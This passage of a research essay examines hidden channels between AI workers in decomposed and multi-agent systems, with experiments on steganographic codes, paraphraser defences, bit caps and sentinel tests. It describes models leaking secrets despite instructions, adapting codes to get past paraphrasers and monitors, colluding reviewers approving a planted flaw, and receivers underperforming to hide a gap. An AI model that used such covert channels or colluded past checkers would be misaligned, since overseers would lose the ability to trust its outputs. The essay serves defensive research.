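If V, the set of methods the reader can use, contains every possible method, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. For a realistic reader it can be much smaller. An encrypted text and its plain version contain the same information about what the sender plans, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But a reader who can't break the encryption can use almost none of the information in the encrypted text. Decrypting the text increases usable information, even though no processing can increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues also show that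 usable information can be estimated reliably from samples, as long as the methods in V are not too complex.

Anwar and colleagues built their measure of steganography on this idea. They replaced log loss with any score an auditor cares about, such as the share of correct answers, and compared the intended receiver with a "sentinel", a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know the code. The auditor measures how much the message raises each reader's score, and the "steganographic gap" is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's.

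For example, suppose the message raises the receiver's score from 50% to 95% and the sentinel's from 50% to 65%. The gains are 45 and 15 points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.67, so two-thirds of the receiver's benefit depends on something that the sentinel, a competent outsider, lacks.

The gap can reveal a code even when the messages look ordinary, because it measures what readers do with them. This works only if the auditor can replay each message to both readers and score their responses safely, and if any effect of the hidden content shows up during the test. The gap's size depends on how useful the hidden content is, not on how many bits it takes up.

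### Results from language models

Anwar and colleagues created the hidden signals they tested. In one experiment, they trained models to track a coin through a series of flips and write out their reasoning. The first model used ordinary words. The second used code words, writing "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Each model then read reasoning written by the others.

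| Model that wrote the reasoning | Model that served as sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four code words | Ordinary words | 0.92 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 0.29 |
| Two code words | Ordinary words | 0.70 |

The sentinel is missing two code words in both of the last two rows, but the gaps are very different. A likely reason is that a model given "Sun" and "Moon" can follow part of the reasoning and infer the rest. When a model read its own reasoning and an identical copy served as the sentinel, the gap was close to zero.

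In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while solving programming problems and inserting a backdoor triggered by a secret input. They then asked various models to find the secret input from the reasoning. The gap grew as they increased the number of training examples from 2,000 to 6,000. It was also smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is generally more capable. The researchers suggest that models from one family may share habits that help them decode each other's text, or that GPT-5's guardrails limited its performance. If the first explanation is right, a sentinel from the receiver's own family will make a leak look smaller.

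A weak sentinel can also distort the result. When most of the reasoning was readable, a small sentinel gained more from it than the larger receiver did, because the sentinel started from a lower score. This made the gap negative, which could have masked a small leak.

Their test with planted leaks used loan summaries modelled on Farquhar and colleagues' task, where the finances alone point to the right decision about 70% of the time. The researchers trained a receiver on six ways of signalling nationality, and trained a sentinel on 1,500 summaries with no signal. The sentinel was right 68% of the time on other summaries with no signal. The table shows the accuracy of the receiver and the sentinel on 1,000 summaries for each signal.

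| How the summary signalled nationality | Receiver (%) | Sentinel (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or in lower case | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| Numbered list or dashes | 100 | 66 | 34 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100 | 73 | 28 |
| Active or passive sentences | 100 | 74 | 27 |
| Neutral report or sceptical one that lists missing information | 100 | 52 | 48 |
| Same facts presented favourably or unfavourably | 100 | 72 | 28 |

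The measure found all six signals, but some of the gaps also had other causes. A sentinel that ignored the signal should have scored about 70%, for a gap of about 30 points. With the headings it scored only 48%, because those summaries were longer and more hedged than the ones it had trained on. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its score rose to 65%, so about 17 of the 52 points came from unfamiliar writing. An unfamiliar style could therefore produce a sizeable gap even without a code. The sceptical reports misled the sentinel by describing missing information as a problem even though it was never requested in the application, and rewriting didn't fix this.

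### A working channel with no gap

Anwar and colleagues also repeated a version of the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model learns by itself to signal nationality through tone. The trained model used the signal to get about 90% of the decisions right. An untrained copy, serving as the sentinel, got 88% right from the same summaries, so there was no positive gap. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the tone was not steganographic by their definition, because any capable model could read it.

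This result wrongly suggests that the limit on workers holds. The second model was not supposed to know the applicant's nationality, but the summary led it to decide as if it knew. A positive gap indicates a private code or a poorly matched sentinel, but it doesn't measure how much forbidden information gets through.

The result also seems to depend on the sentinel's training. In the last row of the table, favourable or unfavourable presentation gave a gap of 28 points, although that signal is much like tone. The sentinel there had been trained on neutral summaries and was apparently little affected by slant, while the untrained copy responded to it. This explanation is only probable, because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

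The auditor's choice of question also matters, because a model's decisions can reveal information that the model doesn't report when asked directly. When Anwar and colleagues asked the trained model and the untrained copy to name the applicant's nationality from the summary, the models were right only 44% and 46% of the time. But nationality determined the correct decision in this experiment, so anyone who knew that rule could have inferred nationality from the models' decisions with 88% accuracy.

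In another experiment, the gap also depended on the question. The researchers used a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places and leaves digits unchanged. Sentinels could still solve mathematical problems from the encoded reasoning, so the gap for correct answers stayed near zero. The gap rose sharply when sentinels had to detect whether the text mentioned being under evaluation, because that information was in the words, which the cipher had encoded. Anwar and colleagues recommend running several such tasks, each based on a specific harm.

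A receiver that knows about the test could also hide the gap by underperforming on purpose. It would have to do about as well as the sentinel, because ignoring the message completely would look suspicious. Auditors can make this harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or by using several sentinels. A receiver that stores the hidden information and acts on it only after the test would show no gap.

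## How can the channels be closed, and what does that cost?

Designers of secure computers accept some leakage. The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for evaluating them, set tolerable rates for covert channels instead of banning them entirely. A rate makes sense for a computer that runs for years, but a question tree involves a limited number of messages, so it is better to cap the total number of bits leaked. Even at one bit a second, a worker could send 900 bits in a 15-minute turn, far more than the 27 bits in Saunders's probably safe set of inputs.

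Each measure below closes some channels and leaves others open, and most of them cost accuracy, time or people.

### Counting messages instead of characters

A character cap doesn't prevent dense text, because writers can use any characters. The designer can instead fix the list of possible messages. If a worker must pick one of 16 replies, her choice carries at most 4 bits. Typed fields can limit answers that don't suit a list. A whole-number percentage carries at most 6.7 bits, and a date within a known year 8.5. A small vocabulary allows phrases but uses up bits quickly. Each word from a list of 1,000 carries 10 bits, so a 27-bit limit would allow two words. None of these limits hold if the form also has a free-text box labelled "other".

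The cap also has to cover the whole run, because ten workers with 16 possible replies each can together send their parent 40 bits. Software can deduct log₂ N bits from the run's remaining allowance whenever someone chooses among N messages. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) proves a similar rule for AI agents: if each turn has a limit on how much it can leak, given everything sent before it, the whole conversation can leak at most the sum of those limits.

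AI models can use nearly all of such an allowance. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave one model a secret with four possible values and told it to keep the secret confidential. Each round, it sent another model one of four ready-made summaries of the same public report, and both models then learned only whether the receiver had guessed the secret. After 24 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, guessed correctly 95% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A designer should therefore count four permitted messages as two bits, even if all four mean the same thing. The cap still held, because no pair could send more than two bits a round.

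Tight limits remove nuance. In Ought's claim-tree experiment, a 200-character quote was sometimes too short to rebut a false claim about a 5,000-character review. Under one setting, Ought's judges also rejected 12 true claims, in six cases at least partly because the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One reviewer spent a paragraph on the small cruelties a character called Ruth puts up with, such as a stranger in a bar spoiling the plot of her novel. The paragraph is positive about the film, but no single sentence in it conveys much about the film's quality.

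### Fixing the wording, order and timing

If every sub-question must follow one of eight standard forms, a parent can no longer signal by choosing between two ways of asking the same thing, but she can still send 3 bits through her choice of form. Software can shuffle the sub-questions, give each the same time and number of calls, and release all the answers together, so that order, budgets and delays carry no hidden information. But then everyone waits for the slowest worker, easy questions get as much time as hard ones, and answers that would make sense only in sequence have to be written to stand alone.

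Tailor built a stricter version for AI agents, in which software rejects any message that isn't in the one standard format, so agents can't signal through the order of a message's fields. Where several plans are equally valid, the system can use a public random number to pick one. Otherwise, agents can send log₂ M bits by choosing among M such plans. In the strictest setting, every message carries a cryptographic proof, and a typical turn took 27.5 seconds. When only a sample of turns was proved, the others took about a third of a millisecond each. These times come from Tailor's own tests of the system.

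Standard forms don't stop leading questions. A form such as "Which line shows that [person] feels [emotion]?" lets the parent fill the second blank with her hunch about Clara. A better form, such as "Which of these four feelings does this line best support?", treats every possible answer alike.

Someone who doesn't know the answer could also rewrite each question. They can't add a hint, but a faithful rewrite will keep any hint the parent included. To remove it, they need permission to change what the question asks, for instance from "Which line shows that Clara doesn't care about the offer?" to "What does Clara do with the letter?" The new question may then miss something the parent had good reason to ask.

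### Rewriting free text

When a task needs free text, the usual defence is to have another model paraphrase every message before delivery. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measures how much hidden information survives paraphrasing.

They first showed that a hidden code could help a model. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political answers that matched the user's views. To infer those views, the model had to work out which presidential election the user's biography referred to. One version began its answer with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for an election year. It matched the user's views 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a version that answered directly. A version that chose its opening sentence at random did no better than the one that answered directly, so the benefit came from the code.

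To test paraphrasing as a defence, researchers hid random strings of bits in answers to 256 general instructions and 254 mathematics questions. They designed the hiding methods themselves because they doubted that models of the time could hide information well enough to give the defence a hard test. GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote each answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. Before rewriting, some methods could hide several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After rewriting, almost every method conveyed fewer than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. This result required a paraphraser that saw the question and kept only what was relevant to it, and an evaluator that penalised odd-looking answers.

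At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 400-character message could carry about 1.2 hidden bits. One such message for each of the 43 questions in Ought's largest tree would add up to about 52 bits. The average can also be low when leaks are rare but large. Roger and Greenblatt estimated capacity from how often the whole string got through intact. By their formula, a 30-bit string that gets through one time in 20 counts as only 1.2 bits per answer.

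Rewriting lowered the quality scores of answers to the general instructions by 8% but had little effect on the mathematics answers. Roger and Greenblatt estimated that using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4 would add 5% to the price and 50% to the delay, at October 2023 prices and speeds. The paraphraser also has to be too weak to understand and preserve the hidden message, which limits what it can rewrite. If a strong model illustrates an idea with an unusual example, the choice of example may carry a signal, but a weaker model may not be able to think of a replacement.

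Tests on newer models are less encouraging. In a second experiment by Dineen and colleagues, the sender wrote its own updates about a security incident, and the receiver had to work out which of four connections was malicious. A monitor checked each update for disclosures. After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol were right 98.8% of the time. Paraphrasing their final updates cut this to 45%, still well above the 25% expected by chance.

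The researchers then ran three new pairs with a paraphraser from the first exchange. All three learned to communicate through it and finished at 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, while matched pairs without a paraphraser reached 100%. Three pairs are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that testing a defence on an established code can overstate how well it works against models that can adapt to it.

The paraphraser also damaged the messages. In one case it described available logs as under active review. Dineen and colleagues judged that only 28 of the 160 final updates were both supported by the report before paraphrasing and factually unchanged after it. The receiver answered correctly on all 28 before paraphrasing but on only 12 after, so garbled facts were not the only cause of the lost accuracy.

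Paraphrasing is weakest against signals in the meaning of a message. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, hid short messages in the kind of reasoning a model used at each step, not in its words. After ordinary paraphrasing, receivers with the code still recovered between 30% and 99% of the messages in full, depending on the model and the task. Recovery fell by 58 to 72 percentage points when the paraphraser was told which kind of reasoning carried the signal and instructed to remove it, but a real defender would have to guess what to remove.

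Anwar and colleagues instead rewarded a paraphraser for closing the gap between the receiver and the sentinel, the trusted reader without the code, and penalised it if the receiver's answer changed. In the coin-flip task, the paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap, mainly by making the text more useful to the sentinel. An inspector could then read the hidden information, but the receiver still got it.

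A designer could ban free text altogether, but that can reduce accuracy. When Zhou and May told three models to answer without writing out their reasoning, accuracy fell by 20 to 33 points on a set of difficult science questions and by 28 to 43 on mathematics problems.

### Workers with no shared history

Single-use workers are a strong defence against conventions that build up over time. In the incident experiment, a Sol receiver that had lost its history with the sender was right only 26.2% of the time, close to chance, although it read the same updates. The designer has to remove nearly all of the history, because a receiver that kept just the last eight rounds still scored 95.6%.

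Withholding feedback also helps close the channels. Dineen and colleagues stopped some games of the four-summaries task after eight rounds and continued each in two versions, one where the pair kept learning whether its guesses were right and one where it didn't. Pairs that kept getting feedback finished about 29 points higher. An experimenter can keep scores secret until the end with almost no drawback, unless the workers need them to learn the job.

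When the workers are people, the designer can assign them to nodes at random, hide their names and ban side chat. This conflicts with Ought's preference for lasting teams. A compromise is to train people together on separate material, then avoid putting people who trained together in the same tree. This requires a larger pool of trained people.

Fresh workers can still guess an obvious code. When the sender used weather descriptions ordered from clear skies to thunderstorms, an order Sol tends to favour, a Sol receiver with no history identified every secret. In one game with Claude Opus 5 as the sender, the first letters of its adjectives revealed the answer, and a receiver with no history got 13 of 16 right.

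Using different models at different nodes sometimes helps. A channel to Sol formed in only three of ten games when Opus sent the messages, but in all ten when the sender was Terra, another GPT-5.6 model. When Zhou and May gave the code and their paraphrased messages to a receiver from a different model family, it usually did about as well as the original receiver. So mixing models may remove some shared habits, but it won't stop a code that any capable model can follow. It can also mean using a weaker model at some nodes.

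Short-horizon training such as MONA removes a reward for developing codes. But Dineen and colleagues' models developed codes during the task, without further training, so a designer would still need the other measures.

### Reusing stored answers

A worker's reply can depend on what she sees in the workspace, x, and on her private state, s, which includes her memories of other nodes. If software stores the first reply to x and gives it to everyone who later presents exactly the same x, later replies depend only on x, so a worker who remembers the passage can't give one parent a better answer than another parent gets to the same question.

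Ought built a prototype called Affable that reuses people's actions in this way. In one test, a person worked through two small expressions in a formal language for describing computations, and Affable could then evaluate every later expression automatically from the stored actions. Two examples can be enough because workers pass data as pointers, which makes many different problems look identical to the person handling a step. The stored actions also form a program, which Affable's developer checked by reading the code.

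The first reply still depends on the first worker's private state. If that worker was contaminated, storing the reply spreads the contamination to every node with the same question. Asking several new workers and storing their most common reply would reduce the risk but require more people.

Storing answers also doesn't prevent signals in the inputs. The software treats two wordings of the same question as different inputs and stores a separate reply for each, so a parent can still signal by choosing between them. Storage also adds a small channel, because a parent that gets an instant reply can infer that the question has been asked before. Adding a fixed delay to replies closes this channel.

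Storing works best with standard forms and fixed answers, because inputs written in free text rarely repeat exactly.

### Quotes that nobody can fake

In Ought's 2019 experiments, neither expert could lie about a quote or its position in the review, so an expert couldn't invent evidence or hide a signal by altering the reviewer's words.

The expert could still choose which words to show. A review of 5,000 characters contains 4,801 different 200-character quotes, so choosing one carries up to 12.2 bits. If quotes can be any length up to 200 characters, there are 980,100 of them and the choice carries up to 19.9 bits. Requiring experts to quote one whole sentence would reduce this to about 5.6 bits in a 50-sentence review.

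Selective quoting can do more harm by misleading a judge than by carrying a code. The word "brats" was an accurate quote, but it made a group of immature adults sound like schoolchildren. Ought's later experiment let a second expert rebut with quotes from the review, but a rebuttal works only if the review contains a sentence that exposes the flaw.

One false claim in that experiment was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The reviewer was glad that the film's artistic treatment of history had spread. The argument lacked evidence for the political part, and the rebutting expert couldn't show that absence with a quote.

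### A worked design

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether isolated readers can answer the question about Clara's feelings without anyone reading the whole passage. Software cuts the 5,000-character passage into eight sections. Eight readers each see one section, the question and its four possible answers: indifferent, torn, insulted and overjoyed. Each reader picks the answer that their section best supports, or "none".

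A ninth worker sees the eight replies and chooses one section to be read again with one of four standard questions. These questions, such as "Which answer does this section count against most strongly?", treat all the answers alike. A tenth worker reads the chosen section and picks one of the same five replies. An eleventh, the judge, sees all nine replies and the ninth worker's choice, and decides what Clara feels.

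The table lists the channels that could reach the judge and the most each could carry.

| Channel | Rule | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| First eight replies | Five choices each | 18.6 |
| Choice of second look | Eight sections, four questions | 5.0 |
| Ninth reply | Five choices | 2.3 |
| Wording | No free text | 0 |
| Order | Software lists replies by section | 0 |
| Timing | Replies appear after three minutes, and a missing one counts as "none" | 0 |
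| Budgets | Every worker gets the same | 0 |
| **Total** | | **25.9** |

The judge can therefore receive 62.5 million different sets of replies to a given test question, which is below Saunders's figure of 100 million. Shared conventions can't raise the total, because they change what a reply means without adding possible replies.

Most of the 25.9 bits are there to carry honest answers. A reader who wants to signal without giving an obviously wrong reply can choose only among defensible ones. If two replies are defensible for every section, the nine readers can together hide 9 bits. The choice of second look adds 5 bits if all 32 options are reasonable, for a total of 14. The experimenter can check these assumptions by asking a separate group which replies they would accept.

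Fourteen bits can still convey a hunch that needs only two. For example, if the ninth worker suspects that Clara is indifferent, he may choose the section about the harvest, and the judge may guess why. The tenth worker gets a neutral question, so at least the hunch doesn't influence him directly.

Some channels don't fit in the table. The experimenter can use a pool of 110 people for 100 passages, assign them at random, give nobody two turns on the same passage and keep scores secret until the end. Each person then takes ten turns on average. But some may have read a passage before the experiment, and no rule in the software stops participants from messaging each other. Supervised sessions would make messaging harder, and a separate group that sees only the question and answers would show how much prior knowledge or guessing helps.

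The design has drawbacks even if it works. Eleven three-minute turns take 33 minutes of people's time, while one person could read the whole passage in about four and a half minutes. A reader can report that the section suggests Clara is torn, but not that she read the letter twice. The design also barely tests how well people write sub-questions, which is a large part of what factored cognition needs.

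To measure the loss of nuance, the experimenter could run a second version in which each of the nine readers adds a 50-character note. Together, the notes would add about 450 bits if written in ordinary prose, or almost 3,000 if readers may type anything. Higher scores could come from honest detail or from a hidden signal, so the experimenter would also need to run the leak tests.

A test with 100 passages takes 1,100 turns for each version. If the judges are right about 60% of the time, the margin of error will be nearly 10 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 370 passages, or 4,070 turns, for each version.

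## What does a hidden channel do to trust in the combined system?

Designers limit what workers read and write to support four claims about the combined system: small pieces of thinking are enough for a hard task, people have checked every input a worker could receive, the transcript shows how the system reached its answer, and different checkers make independent mistakes. Few designers need all four, and a hidden channel can invalidate one claim without affecting another.

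### Small pieces are enough

Suppose ten copies of a model take 15-minute turns on a problem, and each leaves notes for the next. Notes in ordinary prose give the next copy a summary to work from, but shorthand that another copy can expand lets it start almost exactly where the last one stopped. The ten turns then amount to one worker thinking for two and a half hours, with the notes as its memory. If the group solved the problem this way, that would be weak evidence that the problem splits into 15-minute pieces.

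A capable parent can also use other workers as storage by writing facts into its sub-questions and asking for answers that repeat them. Whoever takes over the workspace can then read the facts in those answers. In the transcript, the other workers seem to be contributing to the reasoning, although they are only repeating what the parent gave them.

A success can mislead even without a leak. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, heard from a participant in Ought's Relay experiment that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that eventually somebody, usually the same person, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in one turn. In *solving math problems by relay*, a participant describes the notes more favorably. Some ran to ten pages of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and in a few cases reading them used up the whole 10-minute turn. But on one problem the next step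 was to write a fast test for prime numbers, which the participant could do in a turn without understanding the rest, so the work really was decomposed. Counting solved problems doesn't distinguish decomposition from the work of one strong player, so an experimenter should also check whether the group still succeeds without that player.

### People have checked every input

A lookup table with one row for each permitted input could in principle replace a low-bandwidth overseer, and Saunders used this as a test of what such overseers can do. Anyone who doubts that many calls to a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

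The table also matters for safety because, if people have examined every row, they know in advance how the worker will respond to any message in the set. At Christiano's rate of about 200,000 queries per person per year, examining 10⁸ rows would take about 500 person-years.

If a hidden channel lets the worker see b uncounted bits, the table needs 2ᵇ rows for every original row. Ten extra bits, such as a choice among 1,024 call budgets, raise the work to about 500,000 person-years. Saunders considers 10⁸ inputs probably safe and 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Going from the first to the second takes about 73 extra bits, which is less than 12 arbitrary keyboard characters can carry.

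Memory has the same effect. A person who fills four nodes and remembers them all has read one of 10³² possible combinations, even if every message came from the checked set. People and models also respond to whatever else they see. A real table would have neither problem, because its output would depend only on the input that selects the row, and it would keep no record of earlier inputs.

### One corrupted worker can corrupt others

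Saunders worried about inputs that would turn a worker against the system, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. A worker might also go wrong by chance, and a bigger tree is more likely to contain one that does. If each call independently has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a tree of a million calls has a 63% chance of containing at least one corrupted worker.

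A corrupted worker need not make the combined system unreliable if it can spoil only its own answer, because a parent can ask several workers and follow the majority. Christiano called the general problem of combining fairly reliable workers into a more reliable group "reliability amplification", and thought it was probably solvable. Following the majority doesn't help if the corrupted worker can pass whatever corrupted it to the others.

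Tight limits make it difficult to get a whole argument through. A 400-word argument in ordinary prose contains about 2,200 bits, so at 27 bits a message it would take 82 messages. A worker that starts fresh each time would see only about five words of it. If workers remember earlier messages, or if a corrupted worker finds a channel that nobody counted, the whole argument can get through.

Wentworth described a failure that needs no malice. A worker far down the tree ignores its question and instead replies with a persuasive argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Workers who are persuaded pass it up. A huge tree produces many such messages, and those that reach the top are the ones workers most want to repeat, whether or not they are true. Christiano had listed a similar danger, in which patterns of behaviour spread through a group and come to pursue goals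 of their own. A worker that must pick one of 16 fixed replies can't pass on such an argument unless it has another channel.

### The transcript explains the answer

When workers pass a hidden signal, the transcript still records everything they wrote, but not all of the reasons behind it. For example, an inspector could review the tree that produced the wrong answer that Clara was indifferent to the orchestra's offer. All three sub-answers can be checked against the passage without finding a false statement, because the parent's hunch shows only in the slant of the questions.

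In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the written reasons gave the wrong cause for the model's decisions. An English applicant would read that her margin was too thin, when the model had actually refused her because of her nationality. If she cut her spending in response, she might be refused again.

The transcript is still useful when there is a hidden channel. Experimenters need it to replay messages to other readers, and inspectors can check it for false statements. But an inspector who finds nothing wrong has learned only that the written reasons are acceptable, not that they produced the answer.

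### Checkers make independent mistakes

Suppose five checkers examine a program, and each misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss a given fault only 0.032% of the time (0.2⁵). A channel between them can remove nearly all of this protection, even if they seldom use it.

| How often all five copy one checker's verdict | Faults that all five miss |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.032% |
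| In 1% of cases | 0.23% |
| In 10% of cases | 2.0% |
| Always | 20% |

Copying in one case out of 100 makes the panel seven times as likely to miss a fault. Even the last row may understate the risk, because 20% is an average over all faults. Checkers that agree to approve one kind of fault can miss it every time and still miss only 20% overall, as long as that kind makes up no more than a fifth of the faults. The panel then gives no protection against someone who plants that kind of fault.

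Checkers can also fail together without communicating. Five copies of one model may share a blind spot, and an argument that fools one will probably fool the rest. An experimenter can test for linked mistakes by planting 1,000 faults. If each checker independently missed 20% of them, all five would miss the same fault 0.32 times on average, and three or more joint misses would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Three or more would therefore show that something links the mistakes, but not whether it is a signal or a shared weakness.

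### Are tight limits worth having?

In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano compares kᴬ, the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person, with k⁰, the complexity of the most basic queries, which are too simple to break down further. If kᴬ is greater than k⁰, a group can break any dangerous query into pieces simpler than kᴬ, so no worker ever sees an attack. An attack on the group must then be more complex than an attack on one person. Christiano hoped to repeat this step, building groups out of groups, until no feasible attack remained. A hidden channel defeats this argument because a piece that looks simpler than kᴬ may carry extra information that makes it more complex.

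Christiano did not think that a group of well-behaved workers would necessarily behave well. One worker might ask "What does the user want?" and pass the answer to another who asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question sounds innocent, but together they can commit the group to pursuing its first guess about the user's wishes, with no reason to let the user correct it. In a later discussion, Christiano preferred to ask what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to find out more.

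Wei Dai's objection began with translation, an example Christiano had taken from him. A translator can use much of what she knows only when she sees whole sentences, and she can't explain it well enough for others to apply it in pieces. Dai argued that knowing how to be helpful and keep the user in control may work the same way. To carry out a request safely, someone has to form a picture of the user, work out what the request means and notice where it is ambiguous. Workers who see only fragments can't do this, so the system takes requests too literally and misreads them without detecting the mistake. Dai's example was a system that hacks into a bank when asked to make money, because it fails to predict that the user would object.

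Christiano suggested that the system could learn what it lacked from outside sources, including human experts. Dai answered that this raises the same problem again, because showing an expert a lot of material may corrupt her, and she can't apply what she knows if she sees only a little.

Christiano replied that a system that breaks into the bank out of ignorance is incompetent, while one that hides the break-in to avoid correction has stopped cooperating. He expected a competent system to avoid the mistake. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that never works against the user's control and becomes more competent as the tree grows. Dai conceded that he had misunderstood Christiano's idea of cooperation, and Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive. They still disagreed about whether literal-minded workers can ever become competent enough in combination, and neither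 had experimental evidence on the question.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a present-day parallel. In its tests, teams of AI agents with narrow roles often carried out harmful requests that a single agent refused. The effect varied with the setting, and some teams did better than the single agent.

Saunders drew a different lesson from the same debate. Supporters of amplification often hoped that AI would learn to reason as people do and so inherit their common sense. With tight limits, people would first have to work out how to reason in explicit steps, and the AI would learn those steps instead. Christiano showed how strange this could look with an example in which two debaters argue about a picture that the judge can't see. One says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then defends that claim with simpler ones about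 lines and angles. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily, but he had played only three rounds, which is very little evidence. Even if he is right, the judge would decide what the picture shows after seeing at most one pixel of it.

Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach after working this out, but he still saw value in experiments with loose limits. If splitting a task fails when workers have 15 minutes and ordinary prose, it will also fail when they are limited to five words.

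A parent who slips context into her wording restores some of the understanding that Dai wanted to keep, but only when she thinks to include it. She also gives up the checked inputs, which were Christiano's reason for accepting the loss of ability. If a task needs that context, it would be better to permit it openly and count it.

### Can people split problems at all?

In 2022, Wentworth argued against the assumption behind both positions, that hard problems can be divided into pieces small enough for separate workers. He warned that his post was deliberately one-sided. His main evidence came from ordinary working life. For example, he expected a business owner who doesn't know the law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants to write a worse contract than an owner who was also a legal expert. Businesses have long had good reasons to solve this problem, and he didn't think anybody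 had found a general solution. He accepted that production lines divide some problems very well. But a plan to make AI safe by dividing every problem can fail if one essential piece can't be divided.

A commenter with experience of engineering teams agreed, saying that ten people designing a device have to keep explaining things to each other until they understand much of one another's work. The best fix for a problem with the device's laser may be a different algorithm, which somebody who sees only the laser would never suggest. He expected that replacing the ten with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time would wreck the project. Tight limits remove this overlapping knowledge, so his argument counts directly against them.

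Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a tree of AI workers would differ from an office in several ways. Copies of one model can share a goal, while employees also look after their own interests. A developer can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, instead of teaching each worker separately as a company must. After 100 rounds of amplification with two sub-questions per worker, the result approximates a group of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, far larger than any human organisation.

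Wentworth found the point about teaching every copy at once convincing, but thought supporters should make it central and test it on people. He was not impressed by size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also doubted that shared goals would help much, because he had worked at companies of about 20 people where nearly everyone wanted the same thing and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Dai disagreed, since in economists' models, most such inefficiencies come from conflicting interests.

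The Relay results don't settle the question. Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that one of the harder problems would take more than 50 times as long as it took one person and would probably never be solved in 10-minute turns. Someone who expected the failure and still favoured the approach has little reason to change their mind.

Shah points out that every copy can be taught at once. Copies may cooperate better than office workers because they share habits, but shared habits also make it easier to develop a private code. If a tree of copies succeeds where a company would have failed, experimenters will need to find out how much of the success came from splitting the task well and how much came from the code.

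### Which leaks matter?

How a hidden channel affects trust depends on what people are relying on the system for. Suppose a company sells research summaries, and a sub-agent guesses from the wording of its instructions what the client really wants to know. The summary gets better and nobody is worse off. The same guess would spoil an experiment on whether isolated workers can write such summaries.

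This tolerance is safe only if the company measures everything it cares about. In the loan experiment, the hidden signal made the decisions more accurate. A lender that measured only accuracy would have been pleased with the system and would not have noticed that it was sorting applicants by nationality.

Very few bits are enough to coordinate a failure. Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 changes to a program and hides a flaw in one of them. It needs about 10 bits to tell the reviewers which change to approve. It can avoid sending those bits separately by putting an agreed variable name in the flawed change. Each reviewer then has to read only one bit, which tells it whether to approve the change or judge it normally. A character cap on the reviewers' messages would not prevent this, because the signal is in the code they are reviewing.

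A designer with limited time should probably start with the channels that reach the checkers. An independent checker may still catch an answer corrupted by a leak between two workers, but a leak that reaches every checker can remove the last chance of noticing the error.

### What today's sub-agent systems limit

Some recent AI systems that split a job among sub-agents closely resemble Ought's designs. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that does something close to passing a book by pointer. It stores a long text outside the main model and tells the model only how long the text is, how it begins and how to reach the rest. The model then writes code that cuts the text into slices and calls another model on each.

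The purpose here, though, is to handle long texts. Models get worse at using a text as it gets longer, and a very long text doesn't fit in their context at all. On a test that requires comparing pairs of entries scattered through a text, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself, 43.9 when it could reach the text through code, 58.0 when it could also call a smaller model on slices, and 76.0 with three levels of calls. Deeper trees did not always help. On a related test, Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, scored 48.0 with one level and 26.0 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to coding errors that the extra calls passed along, so ordinary mistakes, like attacks, can spread through a tree.

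The limits are also very loose by Christiano's standards. Each piece of output returned to the main model is short, but the model can keep retrieving more until its context is full. GPT-5's context holds 272,000 tokens, the chunks of text that models read. At roughly four characters per token and one bit per character of ordinary English, that is about 1.1 million bits, or about 40,000 times the 27 bits of Saunders's probably safe set. Zhang and colleagues present the method as a way to handle long inputs, not as a safety measure, and describe guardrails for it as "highly underexplored".

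Other designs isolate workers more strictly, again mainly to save space. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the model opens a fresh context for each subproblem and returns only the answer. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) recommends sub-agents because they lower the maximum amount of text any one context has to hold. Total text goes up, however, because sub-agents can't see the main agent's context and it has to repeat information to them.

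This way of saving space weakens the claim that the transcript explains the answer. In both *LCM* (2026) and *SemaClaw* (2026), a parent has to act on a sub-agent's result without seeing the steps that led to it, though a developer can still keep a full log.

Developers also have a reason to let more information through. *AOrchestra* (2026) compares three ways of briefing sub-agents on 50 tasks from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Sub-agents that got only an instruction lacked essential details from earlier steps, and those that got the parent's whole history were distracted by irrelevant material. Sub-agents did best when the parent chose what to pass on. But a parent that chooses can include its hunches, and a developer who looks only at the score may not notice.

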